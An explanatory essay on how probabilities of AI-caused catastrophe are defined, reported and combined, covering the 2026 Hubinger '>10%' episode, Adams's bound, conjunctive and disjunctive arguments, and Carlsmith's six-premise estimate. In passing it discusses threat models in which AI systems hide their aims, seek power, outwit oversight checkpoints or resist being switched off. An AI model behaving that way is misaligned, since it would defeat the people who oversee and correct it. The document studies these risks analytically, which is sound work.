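# Communicating probabilities and uncertainty in claims of catastrophic risk

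## What a claimed probability of catastrophe means

A claim of catastrophic risk is a claim that a very harmful event may happen. People usually support such a claim either by linking premises into an argument that concludes in disaster or by stating a probability, such as a one-in-ten chance within ten years. Both are common in the debate over whether artificial intelligence could kill or disempower humanity, which became a public quarrel in September 2026.

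On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", he wrote. He put the probability at ">10% within the next decade" and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His reply is reprinted in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026).

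Coxon's post drew over 110 million views within a day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), which traced much of the uproar to Hubinger's reply. Similar figures had circulated among AI researchers for years, but most of the public had never seen them. Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former British Treasury minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport responded with an essay headlined *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought that Coxon had arranged some of the early publicity, including an exclusive in the Wall Street Journal, but that nobody involved had expected the story to spread so far.

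Hubinger's sentence is more precise than most of its kind because it specifies an event, a deadline and whose opinion it is. News reports changed each of these, and some added a condition that Hubinger had not set, even though each change alters the probability.

### Which event

The word "catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* gives the example of a train accident at Kaprun that killed 155 people and that the regional governor called a catastrophe. Few Austrians would use the word for the 552 people who died on the country's roads in a single year. One definition that Stefánsson discusses counts any outcome below a set level of desirability as a catastrophe. Another requires a harm so great and sudden that it seems cut off from the events before it. A third, from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, ranks risks by how concentrated the deaths are, so a one-in-a-million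 chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, although the expected toll is the same. Keeney's definition needs exact probabilities, which Stefánsson points out nobody has for AI.

That leaves a stated threshold as the most workable choice. Under this definition, a catastrophe is an event that causes very great harm, and the speaker has to say how great. Many forecasting studies set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of humanity, which today would mean more than 800 million people. Even the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed 50 to 100 million people, perhaps 3% to 6% of those then alive, would fall short of it.

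An existential catastrophe, by contrast, is defined by its permanence. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve the term for events from which humanity could never recover its full potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but they also include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but AI systems hold power over them for good, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. A plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilization then recovered. Permanent disempowerment might in principle come about with few deaths.

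The events overlap, so a person with one set of beliefs can honestly give several numbers. Suppose someone assigns 10% to extinction, 8% to permanent disempowerment with survivors, and 7% to a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity but allows recovery. Their probability of existential catastrophe is 18%. Their probability that at least a tenth of humanity dies is at least 17%, and it rises to 25% if every route to disempowerment also kills that many.

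AI researchers often use "p(doom)" as an informal name for someone's probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people who use the term mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Lists of p(doom) figures therefore tend to mix answers to different questions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but this doesn't show that he is more worried about extinction than Hubinger is. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher who joined the exchange, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", which is broader than extinction alone. Lambert considers total extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, but gave Hubinger credit for at least naming it clearly.

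### By when

Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", Hubinger "within the next decade", and Marks "in the next few years". The first two phrases sound similar, but Coxon's period ends around 2030 and Hubinger's in 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened by attributing a warning about "this decade" to all three researchers. On the website Auton AI News, Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) combined Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's deadline and attributed the result to Coxon, who had given no number.

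A simple conversion shows how much this matters. Let *h* be the hazard: the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If *h* is the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years is (1 − *h*)¹⁰. A 10% risk over the decade makes that chance 0.9, so

*h* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105,

or about 1.05% a year. The answer is slightly more than a tenth of 10% because each later year counts only if humanity has survived the earlier ones. At the same hazard the risk is about 5.1% over five years and 4.4% from September 2026 to the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would need a hazard of about 2.4% a year, which comes to nearly 22% over the full decade. The muddled report thus more than doubled the risk that Hubinger's minimum figure implies.

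The constant hazard is only a way to compare claims with different deadlines, and it is probably wrong for AI. Hubinger wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He worried that AI would build a smarter successor, so the danger he described lies mostly in years when much stronger systems exist. If the first three years carried no risk, the other seven would each need a hazard of about 1.5% to reach the same 10%. The hazard could also fall later, for instance if people learned how to control such systems. Extending 1.05% a year over a century gives a 65% chance of extinction, which does not follow from Hubinger's post.

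### On what conditions, and in whose judgment

Some probabilities assume that the world will continue on a particular course. Scribner reproduces a chart of experts' estimates for several kinds of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, which assume "the current business path". Others account for everything the speaker expects people to do, including their response to the warning. Malcolm Sharpe, commenting on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, illustrated the difference with an asteroid. The chance that one will wipe out humanity is lower if the estimate accounts for human efforts, because people who saw a large asteroid coming would probably try to deflect it.

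Hubinger attached no condition, so the natural reading is that his figure already allows for whatever companies and governments will do. Maxwell's summary added one, putting the chance at 10% "without proper safeguards". Suppose someone thinks strong safeguards are as likely as not, and puts the risk at 2% with them and 18% without them. That person's overall estimate is 10%. A reporter who described it as the risk "without proper safeguards" would understate the person's 18% estimate for that case by almost half.

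Figures like the 18% are conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability that B is true if A is. The chance that both are true is P(A) × P(B|A). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, stated his fears in this form. He expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment, and if that happens, "most people could die". The first statement expresses a high conditional probability and the second a conditional possibility. Neither includes his probability that anyone will build such a system without better alignment, so a reader cannot calculate his overall probability of mass death from them.

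Hubinger wrote "we" about the belief that AI could kill everyone and "I personally" about the number. BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* presented the first statement as an admission of what "the company believes". That may be a fair guess at what "we" meant, but Hubinger was agreeing with a sentence about "the people building AI", and he did not claim to report a corporate estimate. Many headlines also changed "greater than 10%" to "10%". The original is a lower limit, which someone could have written whether their real figure was 12% or 60%.

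### What kind of probability

In some settings a probability is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happens. For example, a doctor can tell a smoker what proportion of similar smokers develop lung cancer. No such count exists for human extinction by AI, as Gold (2026) objects in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. Gold adds that most lay people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job title assume it is an expert estimate.

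Hubinger's number is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event is about as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten balls. The grounds for a credence can be strong or weak. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid collision with such confidence that Stefánsson treats it as an objective probability, which should guide the beliefs of anyone who knows it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of AI, has put the risk from AI at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

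Uncertainty can also be aleatory, meaning it comes from chance variation, or epistemic, meaning it comes from lack of knowledge. In Stefánsson's example of a known risk, Russian roulette with one loaded chamber out of six, the uncertainty is aleatory if the player spins the cylinder before every shot. In a second game, the uncertainty is epistemic because the revolver is either full or empty, and the player's credence that it is full is one in six. The first shot carries a risk of about 17% in both games. Over two shots, the risk rises to about 31% in the first game but stays at about 17% in the second, because a player who survives the first shot knows the gun is empty.

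Much of the uncertainty about AI resembles the second game. Researchers do not know how hard it is to align a superintelligence, but the answer does not change at random from year to year. Axios observed that inside a laboratory "a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty" about a technology without precedent. Uncertainty of this kind is another reason to doubt a constant hazard, because a few safe years with superintelligent systems in use would be evidence that the danger was smaller than people had feared. Unlike the player, they could not be sure after one round.

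### Possible, plausible, likely and worth acting on

In his first sentence, Hubinger asserts only that AI *could* kill all humans. This means that extinction is possible, in the sense that nothing we know rules it out. A plausible claim is more than merely possible, because it is reasonable to take seriously, but it need not be more likely than not. In everyday speech, a likely event has a probability above one half. A 10% risk is therefore unlikely to come about, and a person who holds exactly that credence is 90% confident that humanity will survive the decade.

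Whether a risk is worth acting on depends not only on its probability but also on how bad the outcome would be and what prevention costs. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. Almost nobody would fly, even if they thought a crash was unlikely. Decision theorists account for this by calculating expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that if a group of researchers could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk, but thinks the work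 is worth doing anyway.

The calculation assumes that somebody can tell a reduction of 0.1 points from no reduction at all, and critics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, doubt that the underlying numbers are reliable enough for this. Still, the calculation explains why people so often misunderstand each other on this subject. A reader commenting on a survey of risk arguments by the research group AI Impacts had assumed the question was whether existential risk was likely, and had often answered no. The reader then noticed that one of the arguments cited a risk of 5%, so it was plainly not meant to show that the risk was likely.

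### What a number and an argument each leave out

A probability alone doesn't explain the reasoning behind it. Hubinger did not spell out how AI systems might wipe out humanity, as a report carried by GDN Online noted, and his figure is compatible with very different forecasts. One person might think there is a 40% chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 25% chance that it kills everyone if it does. Another might put those chances at 12.5% and 80%. If neither sees any other way for AI to cause extinction in that time, both will report 10%. Yet they disagree about how likely superintelligence is to arrive and how dangerous it would be, both of which matter for policy. If it did arrive, the first person would put the chance of extinction at 25% and the second at 80%.

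Unlike a bare probability, an argument built from premises shows the reasons for a claim, but it usually omits the probabilities. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines a two-premise version: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who expects humanity to survive has to say which one fails. This helps the two sides find where they disagree, which a number alone does not.

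Other arguments of this type reach weaker conclusions. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the premises that superintelligence will eventually arrive, that we should allow at least a 1% chance of its arriving within five years, and that humanity might not survive long afterward. It concludes only that we should not neglect the danger. In *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, Lovre says the argument implies nothing about how likely extinction is and regards talk of a precise p(doom) as a distraction. Readers can easily miss these limits. Someone who accepts each step may come away believing that disaster is probable, even though they have agreed only that the premises are worth taking seriously.

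## How probable a conclusion is when each premise is plausible

A person who accepts an argument for catastrophe has judged that the argument is valid and has also judged how probable its premises are. Validity is a question of logic. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The probability of the premises depends on evidence about the world.

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, gives two similar examples, but the premises entail the conclusion only in the first. Suppose you are 90% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test, and 80% sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. You must then be at least 70% sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. Now suppose the three play a tennis tournament in which everyone meets everyone else, and you are 90% sure that Mary will beat John and 80% sure that John will beat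 Sue. You can consistently give any probability, even zero, to Mary beating Sue, because Sue could beat Mary even if Mary beats John and John beats Sue.

### Adams's bound

The 70% comes from a result that philosophers associate with Ernest Adams, although according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) Patrick Suppes established it first, in 1966. Call one minus a claim's probability its improbability. In a valid argument, the conclusion's improbability cannot exceed the sum of the premises' improbabilities. For premises A₁ to Aₙ and conclusion C,

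1 − P(C) ≤ (1 − P(A₁)) + … + (1 − P(Aₙ)).

In the test example the premises have improbabilities of 10% and 20%, so the conclusion's is at most 30%.

If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise must be false too. So the chance that the conclusion is false is no greater than the chance that at least one premise is false. That chance is no greater than the sum of the premises' separate chances of being false, because the sum counts every case with a false premise at least once and cases with several false premises more than once.

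This is reassuring with two or three nearly certain premises, but not with many. In a lottery with a million tickets, the claim that ticket 1 will lose is almost certain, and so is the same claim about every other ticket. Together they entail that no ticket will win, which is false. Adams and Levine generalize this in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. If each premise has improbability ε and the conclusion needs them all, then 1/ε premises are enough to leave the conclusion with no guaranteed probability above zero. Ten premises at 90% are enough, as are two at 50%, and merely plausible premises may be well below 50%.

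A conclusion can remain probable despite many uncertain premises if it would still hold when some of them are false. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey of 1,000 people in which 629 report that they are Democrats. It is much safer to conclude that at least 600 are Democrats than that exactly 629 are, since one wrong report could make the exact figure false. If each report has a 1% chance of being wrong, we should expect about six errors among the 629, and it would take 30 to make "at least 600" false. The chance of that is at most 6.29/30, or 21%, even if the errors are correlated. Most arguments for catastrophe have no such margin for error, because they fail if any one premise is false.

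### Bounds on a chain and the chain rule

For those arguments, the quantity to work out is the probability that all the premises are true together. Knowing only their separate probabilities, p₁ to pₙ, we can say that

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest p.

The lower limit is Adams's bound rewritten. The upper limit holds because the probability that several claims are all true cannot exceed the probability of the least probable one. Edgington illustrates both limits by representing two claims with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 as broken matches of those lengths, laid lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. The matches must overlap by at least 0.7 and can overlap by at most 0.8.

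To get an exact answer we need conditional probabilities. The chain rule for three claims is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

Each factor is the probability of the next claim, given that all the earlier ones are true. We can multiply the claims' separate probabilities only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others.

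If an argument has five premises, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.8. It is 0.8 if the premises are always either all true or all false, perhaps because they all depend on one underlying fact. It is 0 if each is false in a different fifth of the possible cases, so that one is always false. If they are independent, it is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. With five premises at 0.95, the limits are 0.75 and 0.95, and independence gives 0.77. How the premises are related therefore matters much less at 0.95 than at 0.8. People who simply multiply the probabilities are assuming independence, whether or not they notice. Adams and Levine treat independence as an inductive assumption, meaning a further claim about the world that needs its own evidence.

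The probability that all of an argument's premises are true is only a minimum for the probability of its conclusion, since the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Someone may doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to destroy humanity unaided and still fear that a weaker system will help terrorists to do it. If five independent premises at 0.8 entail a disaster, and the disaster has a 10% chance of happening some other way if any of them fails, its probability is 0.8⁵ + (1 − 0.8⁵) × 0.1, or about 39%. Refuting a premise would lower that to 10%.

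### The two-premise argument and four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues apply this arithmetic to their two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Logicians often read "if A, then B" as "either A is false or B is true". On that reading, someone who gives extremely powerful AI only a 10% chance must give the second premise at least 90%, even if they think such AI would be almost harmless. The chain rule avoids this problem because it uses P(B|A), the chance of destruction supposing that AI becomes extremely powerful.

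Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways each premise could fail, leaving humanity to survive. AI may never become extremely powerful, either because the science is too hard (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). Or it may become extremely powerful but not destroy us, either because its goals give it no reason to (alignment) or because people can reliably detect and disable systems that try (oversight). They see a serious obstacle to each: large amounts of money and talent are going into AI; a ban would need worldwide agreement among rivals racing each other; powerful systems would compete with people for resources and control; and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

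Doom requires all four stories to fail, so its probability is the product of four factors. The first is the chance that there is no technical plateau. The second is the chance that there is no cultural plateau, given no technical one. The third and fourth are the chances that the remaining stories fail, each given that all the earlier ones have failed. The paper describes several imaginary estimators. For each estimator, multiplying the first two factors gives the probability of premise one, and multiplying the last two gives the probability of premise two given premise one.

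| Estimator | Chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones fail (technical, cultural, alignment, oversight) | Premise one | Premise two, given premise one | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
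| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The two fans nearly agree about how likely extremely powerful AI is, but they disagree about what it would do. None of these figures is comparable with Hubinger's, because Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead and count near-extinction and a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction.

Small differences at each stage grow when the probabilities are multiplied. The strong optimist's probability of doom is 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to survival, which the optimist puts at 99.99% and the pessimist at 34%, a difference of a factor of about three. Someone who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25% gets a probability of doom between 32% and 81%, although the paper puts the lower end at 24%.

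Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "at least 5%". One of their arguments is that a person who gives the plateaus together an 80% chance must still be 75% confident in alignment or oversight to keep doom below 5%. The arithmetic is right, but 75% confidence is not outlandish. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Raising each story's chance from 50% to 53% takes doom below 5%, and raising it to 60% takes doom to 2.6%. Nobody can tell 50% from 53% on questions like these. Cappelen and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of stories may be incomplete. A fifth story with a 20% chance of succeeding where the others had failed would cut every figure in the last column by a fifth. I think the case still holds against the strong optimist, who has to be 90% sure of each safeguard even after all the earlier ones have failed.

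### Many routes to doom, many conditions for survival

Other writers argue instead that many things must go right to avoid ruin from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. In So8res (2022), *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, he puts the probability of such ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He argues that this is because the world must leave room for a careful project to succeed, researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organization that builds the system must use it well.

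The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* classes this as a disjunctive model, in which any one of several conditions is enough for disaster. Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which multiplies six conditions that must all hold, is its example of a conjunctive one. The labels depend on which outcome one describes. By De Morgan's laws,

not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

not (A or B) = (not A) and (not B).

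If survival requires A, B and C, then the failure of any one of them leads to doom. If any one of them would be enough to save us, then doom requires all three to fail. A list of routes to doom is therefore also a list of conditions for survival, and calling an argument disjunctive does not make it stronger.

The substantive disagreement is over whether one safeguard is enough. If three safeguards each have an independent 50% chance of working, humanity's chance of survival is 12.5% if all three must work and 87.5% if any one is enough. Both views can be partly right, because a single survival story may contain several conditions. For alignment to save humanity on its own, for example, researchers have to find a method and every developer of a dangerous system has to use it. Soares also grants that some of his conditions can make up for others, since a good enough technical solution might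 compensate for a badly run organization.

Dependence between safeguards matters whether survival requires only one of them to work or all of them. Suppose humanity is equally likely to prove competent or incompetent at handling AI, and that each of four safeguards works 80% of the time in the first case and 20% in the second. Each then has a 50% chance of working overall. Treating them as independent gives a 6.25% chance that all four fail, but the correct figure is 20.6%. One failure is evidence of incompetence, so it lowers the next safeguard's chance of working from 50% to 32%, and further failures lower it again. If survival instead requires all four to work, the same dependence raises the chance of survival from 6.25% to 20.6%. Soares accepts this correction to his own argument, acknowledging that however many problems he lists, the probability of survival can't fall below the chance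 that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

Safeguards can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a city in 2030. With no disaster to alarm people, nobody bans further research, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040.

### What makes a slippery slope strong

In a slippery slope argument, someone opposes a modest first step because it would lead, through other steps, to disaster. Corner and Hahn (2007) recount in *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* that philosophers often classed such arguments with fallacies like circular reasoning, though several have since viewed them more favorably. LaFollette accepts in *Living on a Slippery Slope* that some are cogent but would still avoid them in moral and political debate, because people mainly use them to defend the status quo by making change frightening.

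In *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, Walton (2015) looked for a pattern common to all slippery slope arguments. Two features of it matter here: a gray area with no obvious place to stop, and a loss of control somewhere within it. A strong argument has to explain why people who could stop at the first step could not stop at a later one. *Slippery Slopes Revisited* (2020) sets a stricter condition, that the first step must commit the person to the later ones or remove any rational ground for opposing them. A chain reaction of bad effects does not meet this condition. Most arguments about AI catastrophe describe chain reactions, but some include a slippery slope. For example, Cappelen and colleagues warn of "points of no return", as people build AI so deeply into their economies and private lives that resisting the next advance gets harder.

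Psychologists have found a mechanism that could make the later steps of a slippery slope more probable. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments in which the more alike the beginning and end of a slope were, the more likely people were to put them in the same category. Accepting one case can shift the category's boundary and make the next case easier to accept. P(B|A) is then higher than P(B), so multiplying the steps' separate probabilities underestimates the chance of reaching the end of the slope.

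*And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) summarizes evidence that people's acceptance of a slippery slope argument depends on how probable they judge its steps, how much the first and last cases overlap, and who is speaking. This evidence does not show that their probability judgments are accurate.

### Three tests for a chain

Arguments for catastrophic risk often omit a premise that the conclusion needs. The commenter titotal objected that So8res never stated the assumption that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Without that assumption, alignment failure does not entail ruin. Adding it makes the conclusion follow, but someone then has to defend the added premise's probability.

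The probability of each step in an argument should be conditional on the earlier steps, and one reassuring argument about AI shows how easily people get this wrong. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the claim that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a superintelligence. People can decline to build one, keep control of its resources, avoid automating the whole economy, keep it away from weapons, or switch it off. They point out that all but the first of these arise once the superintelligence exists, and that a system that can outwit people at one checkpoint can probably do so at the others. The four later checkpoints together may therefore offer little more protection than one. We can also learn little from switching off ordinary computers about the chance of switching off a system that has foreseen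 the attempt.

Each key word in an argument must keep one meaning throughout. Swoboda and colleagues find that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" risk interchangeably, so evidence for a lesser harm can be mistaken for evidence for extinction. "Extremely powerful" can shift in the same way. If it means "able to do most office work" in premise one and "able to overpower humanity" in premise two, the argument is invalid, however probable each premise seems. Cappelen and colleagues prevent this by defining extremely powerful systems as those with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. Under that definition, AI progress in office work supports premise one only to the extent that it brings those capabilities closer.

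## Multiplying stages, and the biases this brings in

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave a probability to each premise of an argument that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so the chain rule lets us multiply them.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
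|---|---|---|
| Feasibility: people can affordably build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, that make plans, and that understand what power over people would gain them | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that look attractive to use anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
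| Damage: some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that skip a step, for instance because someone builds a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity.

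Most of the doubt is about alignment difficulty and disempowerment. A system might hide its aims until people put it to use, but Carlsmith considers this a fairly specific behavior that developers will be looking for. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the disempowerment stage, in which humanity loses control of its future.

Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable. He got about 0.1% with low figures for every premise and about 40% with high ones. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% but left the six figures in the report unchanged.

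Twelve reviewers gave their own estimates, which range from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median just under 3%. The lowest came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1% and disempowerment 0.5%. The highest came from Nate Soares. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used a three-premise version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix and gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He thought even 77% was probably too low, and most of his remaining hope came from the chance that powerful AI would take longer than he expected.

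Multiplying probabilities can turn moderate disagreements about each premise into a large disagreement about the result. Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, reached a final estimate of 0.4%, while the forecaster Eli Lifland reached 30%, about 74 times higher. They never differed by more than a factor of five on a single premise, but Lifland gave the higher figure on all six. This suggests that someone's general view of how fast AI will advance, or how well institutions will cope, affects their answers to several premises at once.

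### When the first premises come true

By late 2026, feasibility and incentives look close to settled. AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, and companies compete to sell systems that plan and act with little supervision. One can still argue about how well these systems understand what power over people would gain them. If we treat both premises as true and keep Carlsmith's other four figures, the risk nearly doubles:

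0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 9.9%.

This would be the right answer for someone who had learned only that the two premises were true, but anyone who learns that will also know roughly when the systems arrived. Carlsmith's 40% for alignment difficulty is an average over all the ways that powerful planning systems might have arrived by 2070, including a slow arrival in the 2060s. He took some comfort in having fifty years to make progress on controlling the goals of such systems. If they are already here, they arrived before most of that time had passed. There are also more than forty years left before his deadline in which the remaining premises could come true. Soares told Carlsmith that he would give humanity much better odds if AI of this kind came after 2070.

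Early arrival also has advantages. Researchers can experiment on real systems instead of imagining them, and small failures can prompt companies and governments to act before large ones happen. Carlsmith expected many such warnings, which is one reason he gave the damage premise a probability of only 65%.

The total is sensitive to how a person weighs this evidence. Setting alignment difficulty, damage and disempowerment to 50%, 70% and 50% gives about 17%, while setting them to 30%, 50% and 30% gives about 4%. So 10% is a reasonable place to start, but a person who stops there has accounted for only the part of the news that is easy to update on.

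### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of Soares's institute, doubts that people can do this rethinking in advance. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* comes from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

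The comparison is not quite fair to Silver. Besides knowing that Trump had passed four stages, traders in March knew how large his victories had been and which rivals had dropped out. Yudkowsky grants that a low figure in 2015 might not have been crazy, but he objects to the method. He uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for making an outcome look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a probability, and he identifies three errors behind it.

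People fail to condition on the earlier stages. Some multiply unconditional probabilities, but even someone who knows the chain rule can adjust too little. A person in 2021 who thought Garfinkel and Lifland equally likely to be right about AI should have put the probability of catastrophe halfway between their totals, at about 15%. Averaging their figures for each premise and then multiplying the averages gives only 5.9%. This is too low because each premise that comes true is evidence that favors Lifland's view over Garfinkel's. If the first four had all come true, the person should have been 96% sure that Lifland was right, and should have given disempowerment a probability of 78%, not the 55% that comes from averaging the two reviewers' figures.

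Even a careful estimator can fail to condition each stage fully on the earlier ones. Yudkowsky's worst example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. In a reply printed with *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Kaufman said that his probabilities were already conditional. One commenter still doubted that anybody could condition properly on some thirty stages. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If both went well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful business, which would also make revival more probable.

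People also avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose each stage has a 95% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, but an estimator who dislikes sounding certain writes 80%. The overall probability then falls from 77% to 33% over five stages, and from 60% to 11% over ten. A skeptic who wants a low number can therefore get one by adding stages, without giving any stage a probability that looks unreasonable.

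People who cautiously give each of many stages a middling probability can end up far too confident that the final outcome won't happen, because the probabilities multiply to nearly zero. This is consistent with the usual worry that people are too confident, although some commenters on Yudkowsky's post found the two hard to reconcile.

The remaining error is treating an optional stage as required. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an edited version of Yudkowsky's post, gives the example of Silver's final stage, a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. Carlsmith allows for optional stages by adding a percentage point or two to his 5% estimate. Someone who thinks that half the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI lies outside his six premises should double the 5% rather than add a point to it.

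### The same bias in the other direction

An argument that lists routes to disaster has the opposite weakness. Take five independent routes, each with a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. Together they carry a risk of

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%.

An estimator who thinks 2% sounds too sure, and instead gives each of five routes to disaster a 10% chance, gets an overall probability of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The same reluctance to give probabilities near zero or one lowers the estimate when disaster requires every step in a chain, and raises it when any one item on a list would be enough.

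In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, alignment researcher Max Harms imagines someone who reasons that humanity must survive superintelligence this year, then next year, and so on for a century. That person knows nothing special about 2093, so a 99% chance of surviving it seems a fair guess. Multiplying a hundred such guesses implies a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

The other two errors also have counterparts. If all five routes begin with the same failure of alignment, ruling out one of them should lower the probability of the rest, and the total could be as low as 2%. A route that leads only to a serious accident should not count in full, because more must go wrong before the accident becomes a catastrophe. Soares's argument rests on the many conditions that survival requires, so it is open to these errors, just as Carlsmith's is open to those Yudkowsky described.

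### Detailed stories and long lists

Psychologists have found that changing how an event is described can change how probable people think it is.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments on the conjunction fallacy in 1983. The fallacy is judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. Participants read about Linda, a single, outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Of 142 students, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

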